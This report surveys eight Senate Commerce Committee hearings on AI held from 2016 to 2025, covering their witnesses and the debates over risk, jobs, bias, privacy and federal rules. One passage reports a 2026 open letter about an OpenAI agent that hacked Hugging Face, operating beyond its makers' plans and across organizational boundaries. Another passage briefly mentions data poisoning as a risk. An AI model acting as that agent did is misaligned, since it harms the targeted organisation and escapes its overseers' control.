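# Artificial intelligence hearings of the US Senate Commerce Committee, 2016 to 2025: the witnesses and what they said

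## The committee, its AI hearings and how witnesses are chosen

Between November 2016 and September 2025, the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Senate Commerce Committee) held eight hearings on artificial intelligence (AI), where senators questioned invited witnesses in public. The witnesses included university researchers, technology executives, trade groups, consumer advocates, a White House official and the mother of a victim of deepfake pornography (sexual images faked with AI). They disagreed mostly about how dangerous AI is, what its makers should have to disclose, and how much new federal law it needs.

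The technology changed a great deal over those nine years. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who had just chaired the second hearing, explained AI as technology that lets a machine make a decision from data it has collected. He gave spam filters and driving directions as examples (*Wicker Chairs Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). In May 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the committee that more than 500 million people a week used the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, according to the printed record (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

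The Judiciary Committee held the better-known Senate AI hearings of 2023, including the one where Altman testified. The Commerce and Judiciary committees both held AI hearings on the afternoon of September 12, 2023, as Senator Marsha Blackburn remarked in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### What the committee oversees

No Senate committee has sole responsibility for AI. The Senate's standing rules make the Commerce Committee responsible for communications, interstate commerce, consumer products, transportation, science and technology policy, and standards and measurement. AI touches nearly all of these, so the hearings have moved among subcommittees, smaller groups that each handle part of the committee's work.

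The science subcommittee held the first AI hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's archived web page *Space, Science, and Competitiveness* lists among that subcommittee's concerns the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The subcommittee for the internet and telecommunications took up AI in 2017 and 2019, and the one for consumer protection, product safety and data security did so in 2023 and 2024. Depending on the subcommittee, senators discussed AI as a field of research to fund, a component of social media, or a product whose users might be cheated.

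At the 2017 hearing, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said more than 16 federal agencies govern the use of AI and proposed a commission to coordinate them.

### How a hearing works

The chair, the majority-party senator who leads the committee or subcommittee, calls the hearing and chooses its subject and title. The ranking member, the chair's counterpart in the minority party, often helps to arrange it. In September 2025, for example, Ted Budd of North Carolina thanked the ranking member, Tammy Baldwin, for helping to get the hearing on the calendar (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026).

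Choosing a hearing's subject gives the chair considerable influence before anyone testifies. The descriptions of two hearings, held under different chairs, each assumed the chair's own view. In July 2024, when Democrats held the majority, Maria Cantwell of Washington State held a hearing on "the need to protect Americans' privacy." In May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz of Texas was chair, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) said the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation.

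The committee invites its witnesses. Under the Senate's standing rules, a majority of the minority members can insist on calling their own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing. The two parties' staffs usually agree on a single panel beforehand, and the majority fills most of the seats. Some committees publish which party invited a witness. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the House Oversight Committee's web page for an AI hearing, labels one of the three witnesses "Minority Witness." The Senate Commerce Committee's printed witness lists don't include this label, so readers usually can't tell which party chose a particular witness.

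Chairs seem to favor experts from their home states. Wicker's panel included a professor from Mississippi State University, Cantwell's included a law professor from the University of Washington, and Cruz's list for the first hearing included a genomics professor from the University of Texas. These examples don't show whom the minority picked. The committee did explain its choice for May 2025, saying the witnesses would represent the infrastructure, hardware and software parts of the AI supply chain. All four ran or helped run technology companies.

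The committee can also change its witness list shortly before a hearing. It added Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, to the 2017 panel a week before the hearing, according to its announcement, *Committee Announces Hearing to Examine the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

A witness's views can enter the record in three ways:

- **Written testimony** is the prepared statement that a witness files with the committee. It is usually much longer than the spoken opening, for which Wicker allowed five minutes in 2017, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019) shows. In November 2024 Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a consumer organization, spoke for about two printed pages and filed about twelve.
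- **Spoken answers** come after the openings, when senators take turns asking questions. Witnesses have little time to think and cannot always finish, but senators can press them on a weak reply.
- **Questions for the record** are written questions that senators send after the hearing. Witnesses have time to check facts and consult colleagues, so their replies are often more exact, and more guarded, than what they said aloud.

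The written questions deserve more attention than they usually get. In the May 2025 record, Altman's prepared statement takes up about two pages, while written questions to him from nine senators, with the replies, take up about nine pages. These exchanges can take years to appear in print, however. The record of the June 2019 hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), came out five years later.

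Anyone not invited to testify can still submit a letter or statement, and the committee may print it. The September 2023 record includes submissions from three think tanks that had no witness on the panel: the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

Hearings can inform legislation at an early stage, but they do not make law. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, said at a 2019 hearing that it was partly meant to inform a bill he was drafting, which would let people use internet platforms without algorithms selecting content based on their personal data. For a bill to advance, the committee normally has to approve it at a separate meeting. The Senate and the House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

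Most bills never become law. In November 2024 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, opened a hearing by listing five AI bills he hoped would become law within weeks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025). In May 2025 Cantwell complained that seven bills from the committee had stalled in the "lame duck," the last weeks of a Congress after an election. She thought Cruz had not been ready to negotiate.

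### The eight hearings

The eight hearings counted here are those whose official title or committee announcement made AI, or machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), a main subject. The table's entries for the seven hearings from 2017 onward come from the printed records. The 2016 entry comes from the committee's announcement and two press accounts.

| Date | Title | Held by | Presiding | Witnesses and their posts at the time |
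|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2016 | The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence | Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness | Ted Cruz (R) | Eric Horvitz, managing director, Microsoft Research Lab, and interim co-chair, Partnership on AI; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science, Carnegie Mellon University; Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer, OpenAI; Steve Chien, senior research scientist, NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
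| December 12, 2017 | Digital Decision-Making: The Building Blocks of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence | Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet | Roger Wicker (R) | Cindy Bethel, associate professor, Mississippi State University; Daniel Castro, vice president, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation; Victoria Espinel, president and chief executive, BSA (The Software Alliance); Dario Gil, vice president for AI and IBM Q, IBM; Edward Felten, professor, Princeton University |
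| June 25, 2019 | Optimizing for Engagement: Understanding the Use of Persuasive Technology on Internet Platforms | Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet | John Thune (R) | Tristan Harris, executive director, Center for Humane Technology; Maggie Stanphill, director of user experience, Google; Stephen Wolfram, founder and chief executive, Wolfram Research; Rashida Richardson, director of policy research, AI Now Institute |
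| September 12, 2023 | The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence | Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security | John Hickenlooper (D) | Victoria Espinel, chief executive, BSA; Ramayya Krishnan, dean, Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon University; Sam Gregory, executive director, WITNESS; Rob Strayer, executive vice president of policy, Information Technology Industry Council |
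| July 11, 2024 | The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant | Full committee | Maria Cantwell (D) | Ryan Calo, law professor, University of Washington; Amba Kak, co-executive director, AI Now Institute; Udbhav Tiwari, director of global product policy, Mozilla; Morgan Reed, president, ACT (The App Association) |
| November 19, 2024 | Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams | Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security | John Hickenlooper (D) | Hany Farid, professor, University of California, Berkeley; Justin Brookman, director of technology policy, Consumer Reports; Mounir Ibrahim, chief communications officer and head of public affairs, Truepic; Dorota Mani, mother of a deepfake pornography victim |
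| May 8, 2025 | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation | Full committee | Ted Cruz (R) | Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive, OpenAI; Lisa Su, chair and chief executive, Advanced Micro Devices; Michael Intrator, co-founder and chief executive, CoreWeave; Brad Smith, vice chair and president, Microsoft |
| September 10, 2025 | AI've Got a Plan: America's AI Action Plan | Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness | Ted Budd (R) | Michael Kratsios, director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |

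The committee's website can mislead readers about who held a hearing. Its pages for *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019) and *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024) are headed "Full Committee Hearing," although subcommittees held both. The 2019 hearing's title does not include AI, but the hearing qualifies because its announced subject was machine learning on internet platforms.

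Two other hearings come close to counting as AI hearings. In January 2020, five federal officials, including Kratsios, testified on "industries of the future." The agenda covered AI, advanced manufacturing, quantum information science, biotechnology and wireless networks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Industries of the Future*, 2023), though the trade publication Next TV headlined its report *Senate Commerce Schedules AI Hearing*.

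A subcommittee hearing on December 9, 2021 is harder to classify. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2021), said the hearing would consider legislation on platforms' use of technology to manipulate users. Senator Thune's office said in *Thune Questions Industry Experts on Big Tech's Use of Persuasive Technology* (2021) that the questioning dealt with "algorithms and artificial intelligence." The subject is very close to that of the 2019 hearing, and a slightly looser rule would bring the count to nine hearings.

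Across the eight panels, 29 people made 30 appearances, since Espinel testified twice. Half of the appearances were by people from technology firms or their trade associations, counting OpenAI, a nonprofit in 2016, as a firm. Six were by university professors or deans, and six by people from think tanks, research institutes and advocacy groups. The mix of witnesses changed with the chairs. In 2023 and 2024, under Democrats, five of twelve witnesses spoke for industry. In 2025, under Republicans, the only witnesses were four company leaders and a White House official. Changes in testimony from year to year may therefore reflect a change in who invited the witnesses, and not necessarily a change in expert opinion.

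### Who testified in 2016, and was it the first?

Sources differ on the size of the first panel. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) listed the four witnesses in the table and a fifth, Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center. Senator Cruz's office also gave five names on the day of the hearing, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

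But the press release warned that the list might change, and said only that Cruz had "invited" five people. Accounts of the hearing give four witnesses. The Computing Research Association, a group of computing researchers to which Moore had ties, published *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* the same day, and its list of those who appeared leaves out Futreal. Route Fifty, a news outlet for state and local government, also counted four. Futreal most likely dropped out after the committee published the list, so four is the better number.

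Cruz said in the opening statement that this was the first hearing in Congress devoted solely to AI, and the press release repeated the claim. Route Fifty wrote more cautiously that the hearing "was billed as" the first, and the Computing Research Association reported the claim as Cruz's opinion. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called the hearing "an important first opportunity" for senators to understand what AI might do in his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*.

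## Early testimony on danger, jobs and biased algorithms, 2016 to 2019

The first hearing took place on November 30, 2016, seven weeks after the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with 23 policy recommendations. The Senate Commerce Committee mentioned the report when it announced the hearing, and two witnesses, Greg Brockman and Andrew Moore, endorsed parts of it. All four witnesses worked for research organizations and agreed that the government should spend more on AI research.

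### What the 2016 witnesses asked for

Brockman argued that AI companies should compete on applications but cooperate on basic research into general techniques. He wrote that the industry labs were already "publishing everything they discover," because publication led to faster breakthroughs and attracted top scientists. Companies protected themselves by keeping product details secret. For example, Google's subsidiary DeepMind published the techniques it had used to master Atari video games, but not how it used them to make Google's data centers more efficient.

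Brockman also wanted more public contests, because they show how fast a technology is improving. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a 150-mile race for self-driving cars in the Mojave Desert, and the best car drove seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder course through city-like streets. But Brockman thought fixed sets of test questions would be a poor measure of systems that act in the world. He asked the government to support new kinds of contests, monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and predict when important applications would arrive.

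Third, he asked for early coordination on safety. He wrote that engineers had added security to the internet as an afterthought and that companies were still dealing with the consequences. He proposed meetings between government and industry where AI companies could learn what to monitor in their own work to give officials the data they needed to make policy.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave a fuller list of dangers. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, was especially concerned about safety in the "open world," where a system meets situations that its designers never modeled or tested. He suggested mathematical proofs that limit what a system can do, constant monitoring and designs that fail safely. He also warned that:

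- attackers could slip false examples into the data from which a system learns;
- companies could infer private facts about people from data that seems harmless;
- systems could influence people's beliefs and behavior without their noticing;
- models that advise judges on bail could repeat biases in the data behind them.

Horvitz also mentioned the fear that AI systems might modify themselves, which he treated as a subject for research. His main proposal on ethics was mild. He wrote that, as experience grew, it might make sense to have formal industry standards that reflect a consensus but "do not impede innovation." That condition could rule out many standards, since most safety requirements slow some work.

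Moore, a computer science dean and former Google vice president, worried most about the supply of AI experts. In *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, Moore (2016) estimated that one graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's profits. He said universities could not match the resulting pay and were losing the professors who train new experts. He suggested multiyear "star grants" for the top 100 researchers.

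Moore also called for a science of safety and trust, because the usual ways of verifying software don't fully work for systems that keep learning. He wanted new approaches to regulation too, mainly rules that would help products reach the public, as early policies on self-driving cars had done. He warned that without new approaches, AI would stagnate or, more likely, American inventions would "take root abroad."

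Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory said that exploring the solar system's less accessible corners would take AI, but that companies had "no clear financial motive" to develop it, The Register reported in *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. This was a good argument for public funding, since a company has little reason to build AI for a probe with no paying customers.

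### The question about Elon Musk's "demon"

According to the Computing Research Association, Cruz also brought up Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Elon Musk was right to worry that we might be "summoning the demon." Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, Brockman's organization.

The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat. Moore compared current systems to "idiot savants" and, according to The Register, explained that "they are only able to search the space we prescribe really well." Brockman thought general AI, which could handle many kinds of task, might be "ten to a hundred years away." He preferred to work on questions that researchers could answer now.

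But everyone on the panel said it was time to start thinking about the dangers, and Horvitz told senators that imagining bad outcomes was useful for preventing them. He also raised the more immediate problem that nobody had settled who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake.

### Did the argument for research first hold up?

The witnesses put it in different ways, but their shared argument went roughly like this:

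1. Today's AI systems are narrow, meaning that each does one kind of task.
2. General AI is far away, or at least nobody can predict when it will come.
3. So the government should fund research and measure progress now.

Following this advice would not have required Congress to restrict anything.

The claim that AI systems were narrow was accurate in 2016, but the witnesses expected that to change. Brockman wrote that the field was already moving from narrow systems to general ones, and Moore thought deep learning, a method that trains large networks of simple computing units on data, could make that possible. A year later, Princeton's Edward Felten told senators that policy should focus on narrow AI for at least another decade. The assumption that AI was narrow lasted about half that long. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, exactly six years after the first hearing. Hickenlooper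 (2023), in *Opening Statement As Delivered*, used Siri and Alexa as examples of narrow AI and said the world was now "far beyond" them, with systems that could plan a trip, create artwork and remix a song.

Narrow systems can also do plenty of harm, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the committee in a 2016 statement. EPIC asked senators to support "algorithmic transparency," which broadly means letting people know how automated systems reach decisions about them (*Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). At the time, the group was involved in legal cases over three technologies that could affect someone's privacy or freedom without general intelligence: drone surveillance, risk scores for travelers and forensic DNA software whose source code was secret.

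Moore's own testimony gave another example, software that could work out a caller's appearance, background and surroundings from voice alone. He said it had helped the Coast Guard pursue people who made hoax distress calls. He presented this as a success, and it may have been, but a legislature might want to regulate such a tool well before general AI exists. EPIC had the stronger argument on this point, because the distance to general AI is no reason to put off rules for systems already in use.

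Brockman gave such a wide range for when general AI would arrive that it's hard to call it a forecast. The early end of the range came in November 2026. His written statement described general systems as able to "solve many tasks and improvise new solutions when they run into trouble." The leading AI systems now do this, so by that description general AI took less than ten years. If he meant a machine that equals people at everything, whether he was right is still an open question.

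The judgment that there was no imminent threat was reasonable for 2016, but it did not stay reasonable for long. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (July 2026) addressed the hacking of Hugging Face, an AI company, by an OpenAI agent. Unlike Moore's "idiot savants," which could only search where people told them to, this agent went somewhere its makers had not planned. The letter warned of "sustained unanticipated operations that cross organizational boundaries" and blamed decisions that OpenAI made while developing and testing the system.

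The uncertainty about timing was a good reason to start measuring AI early, as Brockman wanted, but a weaker reason to delay rules, because a law or a reliable safety method can take years to develop and general AI might have been only ten years away.

In 2023 the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models, which was close to what Brockman had requested seven years earlier. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. But measurement only helps if someone acts on the results, and Brockman did not say what level of capability should lead Congress to step in.

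His claim that the labs published everything has held up worst, and it was too strong even at the time. The Register pointed out that Google and Facebook often published their research, but that there were no papers from Apple and none showing how IBM's Watson or Microsoft's Cortana worked. Brockman told senators at the hearing, "The biggest risk is that we lose the openness we have." His own company, OpenAI, contributed to that loss in 2023, when it released its GPT-4 model but withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety.

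Moore's warning about regulation has not come true so far, at least for AI in general. American companies built ChatGPT and its main early rivals without a comprehensive federal AI law. His warning may still apply to products such as self-driving cars, which need permission to use public roads.

### Jobs

Moore told senators that the shortage of trained workers kept him up at night. He wanted to prepare a million high school students to join the AI industry. Horvitz saw an "urgent need" for retraining and warned that the income gap between people with and without technical skills could widen. Neither offered a detailed plan for workers who lost their jobs, and Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* noted that the hearing dealt little with concrete solutions.

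The witnesses at the second hearing, in December 2017, discussed the economics in more detail. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation criticized an Oxford study that predicted automation could eliminate 47 percent of US jobs within 20 years. In his written statement, he gave three reasons for doubting it. The study counted jobs that machines were unlikely to take, such as barber and fashion model. The productivity growth it implied was only slightly higher than in the mid-1990s, when employment was strong. It also assumed that lost jobs are not replaced. Castro argued that higher productivity lowers prices or raises wages, so people spend more and create demand for new work. He still expected some workers to lose their jobs, and supported retraining and better unemployment insurance.

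Dario Gil of IBM said that AI would automate only some of the tasks that make up a job, and that workers would then earn more for the tasks machines can't do. He opposed a tax on automation because he thought it would only punish progress. Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software trade group, was more worried about a lack of skilled workers. She cited a forecast of 1.4 million computing jobs by 2020, but only 400,000 computer science students qualified to fill them.

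The optimism of Castro and Gil depended on the same premise as the 2016 testimony about danger. New spending creates work for people only if people can do some things better or more cheaply than machines. That is a safe assumption when every AI system is narrow, but less so as systems get more general, and we can't learn much about that case from earlier technologies.

### Bias, explanations and existing law in 2017

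Senator Brian Schatz, the ranking member, opened the 2017 hearing by complaining that AI can be a "black box" that reaches conclusions without showing its reasoning. He said the government should not buy or use AI systems that it can't explain, especially for decisions about citizens' lives.

Felten described three ways bias gets into AI systems. If developers train a system to copy past decisions, and those decisions were biased, it will probably copy the bias. If most of the training data comes from one group of people, the system may work worse for everyone else. Even with ideal data, statistical quirks can favor larger groups over smaller ones. He thought better data and algorithms could reduce all three problems, and he reminded senators that the alternative, human judgment, is also biased.

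The other witnesses mostly shared his confidence. Cindy Bethel of Mississippi State University said that AI would be only as good as its data. Gil said IBM was working on tools to find and remove illegal bias in training data, and Espinel thought AI could make human decisions fairer.

Castro went furthest, arguing that the market would often solve the problem without regulators. If some lenders' algorithms wrongly rejected minority applicants with good credit, he wrote, other lenders would have a reason to win those customers. This could work when a competitor can spot the mistake. But if all the lenders trained their systems on similar records of past loans, they would all tend to learn the same bias, by Felten's account, and no lender would notice the missed customers.

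The witnesses disagreed more about explanations. Gil said doctors may need to give specific reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system suggested. Espinel agreed that companies should provide "meaningful information" about their systems, but said the right amount depends on the context. Castro opposed a general requirement for explanations. He criticized the European Union's new data protection law, which he said gave people a right to an explanation and to human review of automated decisions. He said these rights would make it hard to build a business on complex algorithms, and he wanted regulators to judge outcomes instead.

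EPIC took the opposite view in a letter that the committee printed with the record. In its summary of the letter, EPIC (2017) said that many organizations were making decisions with opaque techniques they did not understand, and that transparency was critical for democratic accountability. The dispute is partly about whom the rule should serve. A regulator with enough data can check outcomes and find that a lender treats a group unfairly, but a person who has been refused a loan can't do this and needs to know the reason to challenge it.

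Human review also has problems. Bethel said that most people prefer to keep a human involved when lives are at stake, but she described research on self-driving vehicles showing that people who are not actively driving may be too unaware of their surroundings to take over at short notice. A person who approves an algorithm's recommendations all day may have a similar difficulty.

None of the five witnesses asked for a broad new AI law in their opening statements:

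| Witness | Position on new law |
|---|---|
| Felten | No special rules for AI yet; agencies should adapt existing ones and hire more experts |
| Castro | Rules for particular industries, and penalties only for companies that cause real harm |
| Espinel | Open government data, digital trade, and investment in research and training |
| Bethel | A "light regulatory touch" |
| Gil | Public investment and policy support; no tax on automation |

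Schatz agreed that many existing laws worked well, but saw gaps. Employers may not ask job applicants about their religion, for example, yet software can guess it from social media. He wanted his proposed federal commission to take up such questions. According to Techdirt's *Washington's Growing AI Anxiety*, the idea might be politically impossible because industry and the political right would probably oppose it.

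Castro answered examples like Schatz's by saying that companies cannot use AI to get around discrimination law. He was right about the law, but to enforce it, someone has to find out what the software inferred and whether that affected the decision. Enforcing the existing laws he relied on may therefore depend on some of the transparency he resisted.

Industry positions changed over time. Espinel returned to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2023 and supported a federal requirement that companies review and document the harm AI could do in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. In May 2025 the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft urged a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

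### Algorithms that hold attention, 2019

The manipulation Horvitz had warned about in 2016 was the main subject of the Senate Commerce Committee's June 2019 hearing on persuasive technology. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, argued that platforms compete for attention by exploiting human weaknesses, and that they should have a duty to act in their users' interests, as doctors and lawyers do. Maggie Stanphill of Google said persuasion was not central to the company's designs and pointed to its tools for limiting screen time. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, was concerned about discrimination and wanted companies to give up the trade secrecy claims that block outside scrutiny. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubted that anyone could fully explain how modern AI selects content. He proposed letting users choose among independent companies to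 rank what they see. That would weaken the platforms' control, though many users might choose the ranking that made it hardest to stop watching.

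## How much federal law: privacy, licensing, standards and state rules, 2024 to 2025

Three hearings between July 2024 and September 2025 dealt mainly with how much federal law AI needs. At the first, witnesses discussed what a national privacy law should contain. Control of the committee then changed, and at the two hearings in 2025 senators spent more time on which rules would slow American companies down.

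### Privacy, July 2024

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as medical records, and a growing number of states have broader laws. Maria Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had proposed the American Privacy Rights Act to set one national rule. The House committee called off a vote on the bill two weeks before Cantwell's hearing.

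Cantwell opened with cases of companies using data in ways people didn't expect (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, 2025). A Seattle man's car insurance went up 21 percent because his Chevy Volt had recorded how he drove and shared the details with data brokers. A nonprofit suicide crisis line had passed data from its conversations to a for-profit affiliate, which used it to train an AI product. Cantwell also cited a projection that developers could run out of new, high-quality public data as early as 2026, and she feared they would then turn to private data.

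Selling driving records doesn't require AI, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave three reasons why AI makes such problems worse. AI increases the demand for data, so companies scrape the internet and keep their own records indefinitely. It can "derive the intimate from the available," as when the retailer Target reportedly used subtle changes in customers' shopping in 2012 to work out which of them were pregnant. It also adds to the power companies already have over customers, because companies control what people see online and can use psychology to influence their choices.

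Inferences are especially hard to regulate through privacy law. Many privacy rules rely on consent, but a shopper who lets a store record her purchases may not know that they could reveal a pregnancy. Eric Horvitz raised this problem in 2016, and the Target example is even older. AI did not create the problem, but it makes such inferences easier and extends them to more kinds of data.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued for data minimization, a rule that a company may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. This would limit what companies can infer about people, because they would have fewer records to analyze. Kak was also concerned about the power large technology firms get from their data. Unless a minimization rule covered the data these firms already hold, it could protect them from new competitors, who would have to start with less.

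Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that companies can design their products to protect privacy. For example, some AI software can run on a person's phone or computer, so the data never reaches the company. But Cantwell said companies that protect privacy are at a disadvantage when their competitors don't. A law that applied to everyone would reduce that disadvantage.

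Morgan Reed of ACT, a trade group for app developers, argued for a single national privacy rule because small firms can't easily afford lawyers to follow different rules in each state. The problem is real, but ACT doesn't speak only for small firms. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of the group's funding.

Ted Cruz also wanted a national standard, but he opposed this bill. He said it gave too much power to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and that the bill's civil rights rules for algorithms would help officials police speech. He also thought it would favor giant companies, which can afford to comply. House leaders had cut the civil rights section from their latest draft in June, which lost them the support of civil rights groups.

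The bill expired when that Congress ended. In September 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn said Congress had been trying to pass an online privacy law for 13 years. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI had given senators another reason to pass one when he said that people share more with AI systems than they did with earlier technologies, and that the systems are most useful when they have a lot of information about a person.

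### Four executives on rules, chips and power, May 2025

Cruz opened the May 2025 hearing by asking Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet in the 1990s. The four executives broadly agreed. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, they made more requests about electricity, construction and exports than about rules for AI itself.

| Witness | Regulation | Export controls | Energy |
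|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | One light federal framework; no heavy prior approval | Get "the whole world on the U.S. stack," from chips to applications | Much more generation, with natural gas in the short term and nuclear power later |
| Lisa Su, AMD | Consistent policies; agreed with Altman about prior approval | Simple, enforceable rules that give allies broad access | More power for chip factories and data centers |
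| Michael Intrator, CoreWeave | Nationally consistent rules | Controls aimed at specific security threats | Faster permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centers |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Avoid preapproval, including by states | Keep security standards for data centers; drop numerical caps on chips | Faster federal permits and half a million new electricians over ten years |

The export dispute was over a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Smith said the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on American suppliers. Su warned that countries without access to American chips would adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time." Her company sells chips and stood to gain from looser rules, but Cantwell and Cruz had also opposed the rule. The Trump administration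 announced within a week that it would rescind the rule.

On energy, Smith said Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. Intrator called the permitting process "excruciating." Citing a government report, he said data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028.

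Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania worried that households would pay for this through higher electricity bills. Smith replied that Microsoft adds as much electricity to the grid as it uses and asks regulators to raise its own rates to pay for grid improvements. That is a good policy if Microsoft follows it everywhere, but it doesn't bind other companies.

The executives said much less about the dangers of AI. Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI at roughly human level, would create "new risk areas," and said OpenAI tested its models relentlessly for this reason. He was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office. When Senator Gary Peters of Michigan recalled Altman telling him that AI could eliminate more than 70 percent of jobs, Altman said the change could be fast and that the best preparation was to give people the tools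 early. Smith described the safety board that reviews OpenAI's models jointly with Microsoft, and acknowledged that algorithms can discriminate. Su and Intrator saw the United States losing its lead as the main risk.

Cantwell asked each witness whether the country needs NIST to set standards. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Su, Intrator and Smith said yes.

The disagreement was smaller than it sounds. Smith explained that NIST adopts standards but does not necessarily create them. Altman later said he was fine with a government body adopting standards once the industry had worked them out, but was nervous about setting them too early. Cruz was more suspicious and said "standards" was often a code word for regulations. A later law or government contract could indeed require companies to follow NIST's voluntary standards.

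### Altman's change of position on licensing

Altman had sounded different two years earlier, in May 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what rules he would choose, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." The agency could also revoke licenses, and Altman wanted independent audits as well.

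In May 2025 Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

These answers don't strictly contradict each other. The 2023 proposal covered only the most capable models, while Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process without saying which models it would cover. But requiring a license before a company can release a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not bring up the narrower version when he had the chance. He praised outside testing, but in reply to a question from Senator John Hickenlooper about voluntary testing.

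Altman partly explained the change when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said no, some policy was good, but he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. His one concrete example of harm was that Europeans had to wait longer for OpenAI's new features and models. That does hurt users, but a delay of some months is far from a disaster. It's also odd that his support for binding rules weakened as he came to expect AGI sooner, since he had originally justified licensing by the risks of more powerful models.

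### The Action Plan and the SANDBOX Act, September 2025

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, discussed the administration's AI Action Plan with the committee in September 2025. The plan, released on July 23, had three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. It also said the federal government should not direct AI-related funding to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

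When Peters asked who would decide which laws were prudent, Kratsios said the agencies providing the money would, according to the committee's record. Peters then described new Michigan laws that make it a crime to use AI for sexual exploitation, and asked for a promise that the state would not lose funds over them. Kratsios didn't give one, saying he had no control over agency budgets. States therefore could not tell in advance which laws might cost them money.

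Kratsios said AI rules that differ by state were "anti-innovation" and helped large companies, which have "armies of lawyers" to deal with them. He wanted separate rules for each use of AI instead of one general federal law, since a medical diagnostic tool and a self-driving car need different rules, and existing agencies already regulate both.

Cruz used the hearing to promote his SANDBOX Act. It would set up a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test products under temporary waivers of existing rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, a press release with his prepared remarks, explains how it would work:

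- Anyone who develops or uses AI could identify a federal regulation that stands in the way and ask the government to waive or modify it.
- The government could grant the request for two years.
- The applicant would have to sign an agreement that includes a responsibility to reduce risks to health or consumers.

The program would be part of Kratsios's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, whose state had just started an AI sandbox, doubted that it belonged there. The office advises the president and does not regulate any industry. Kratsios told Cantwell that the agencies would make the decisions about sandboxes.

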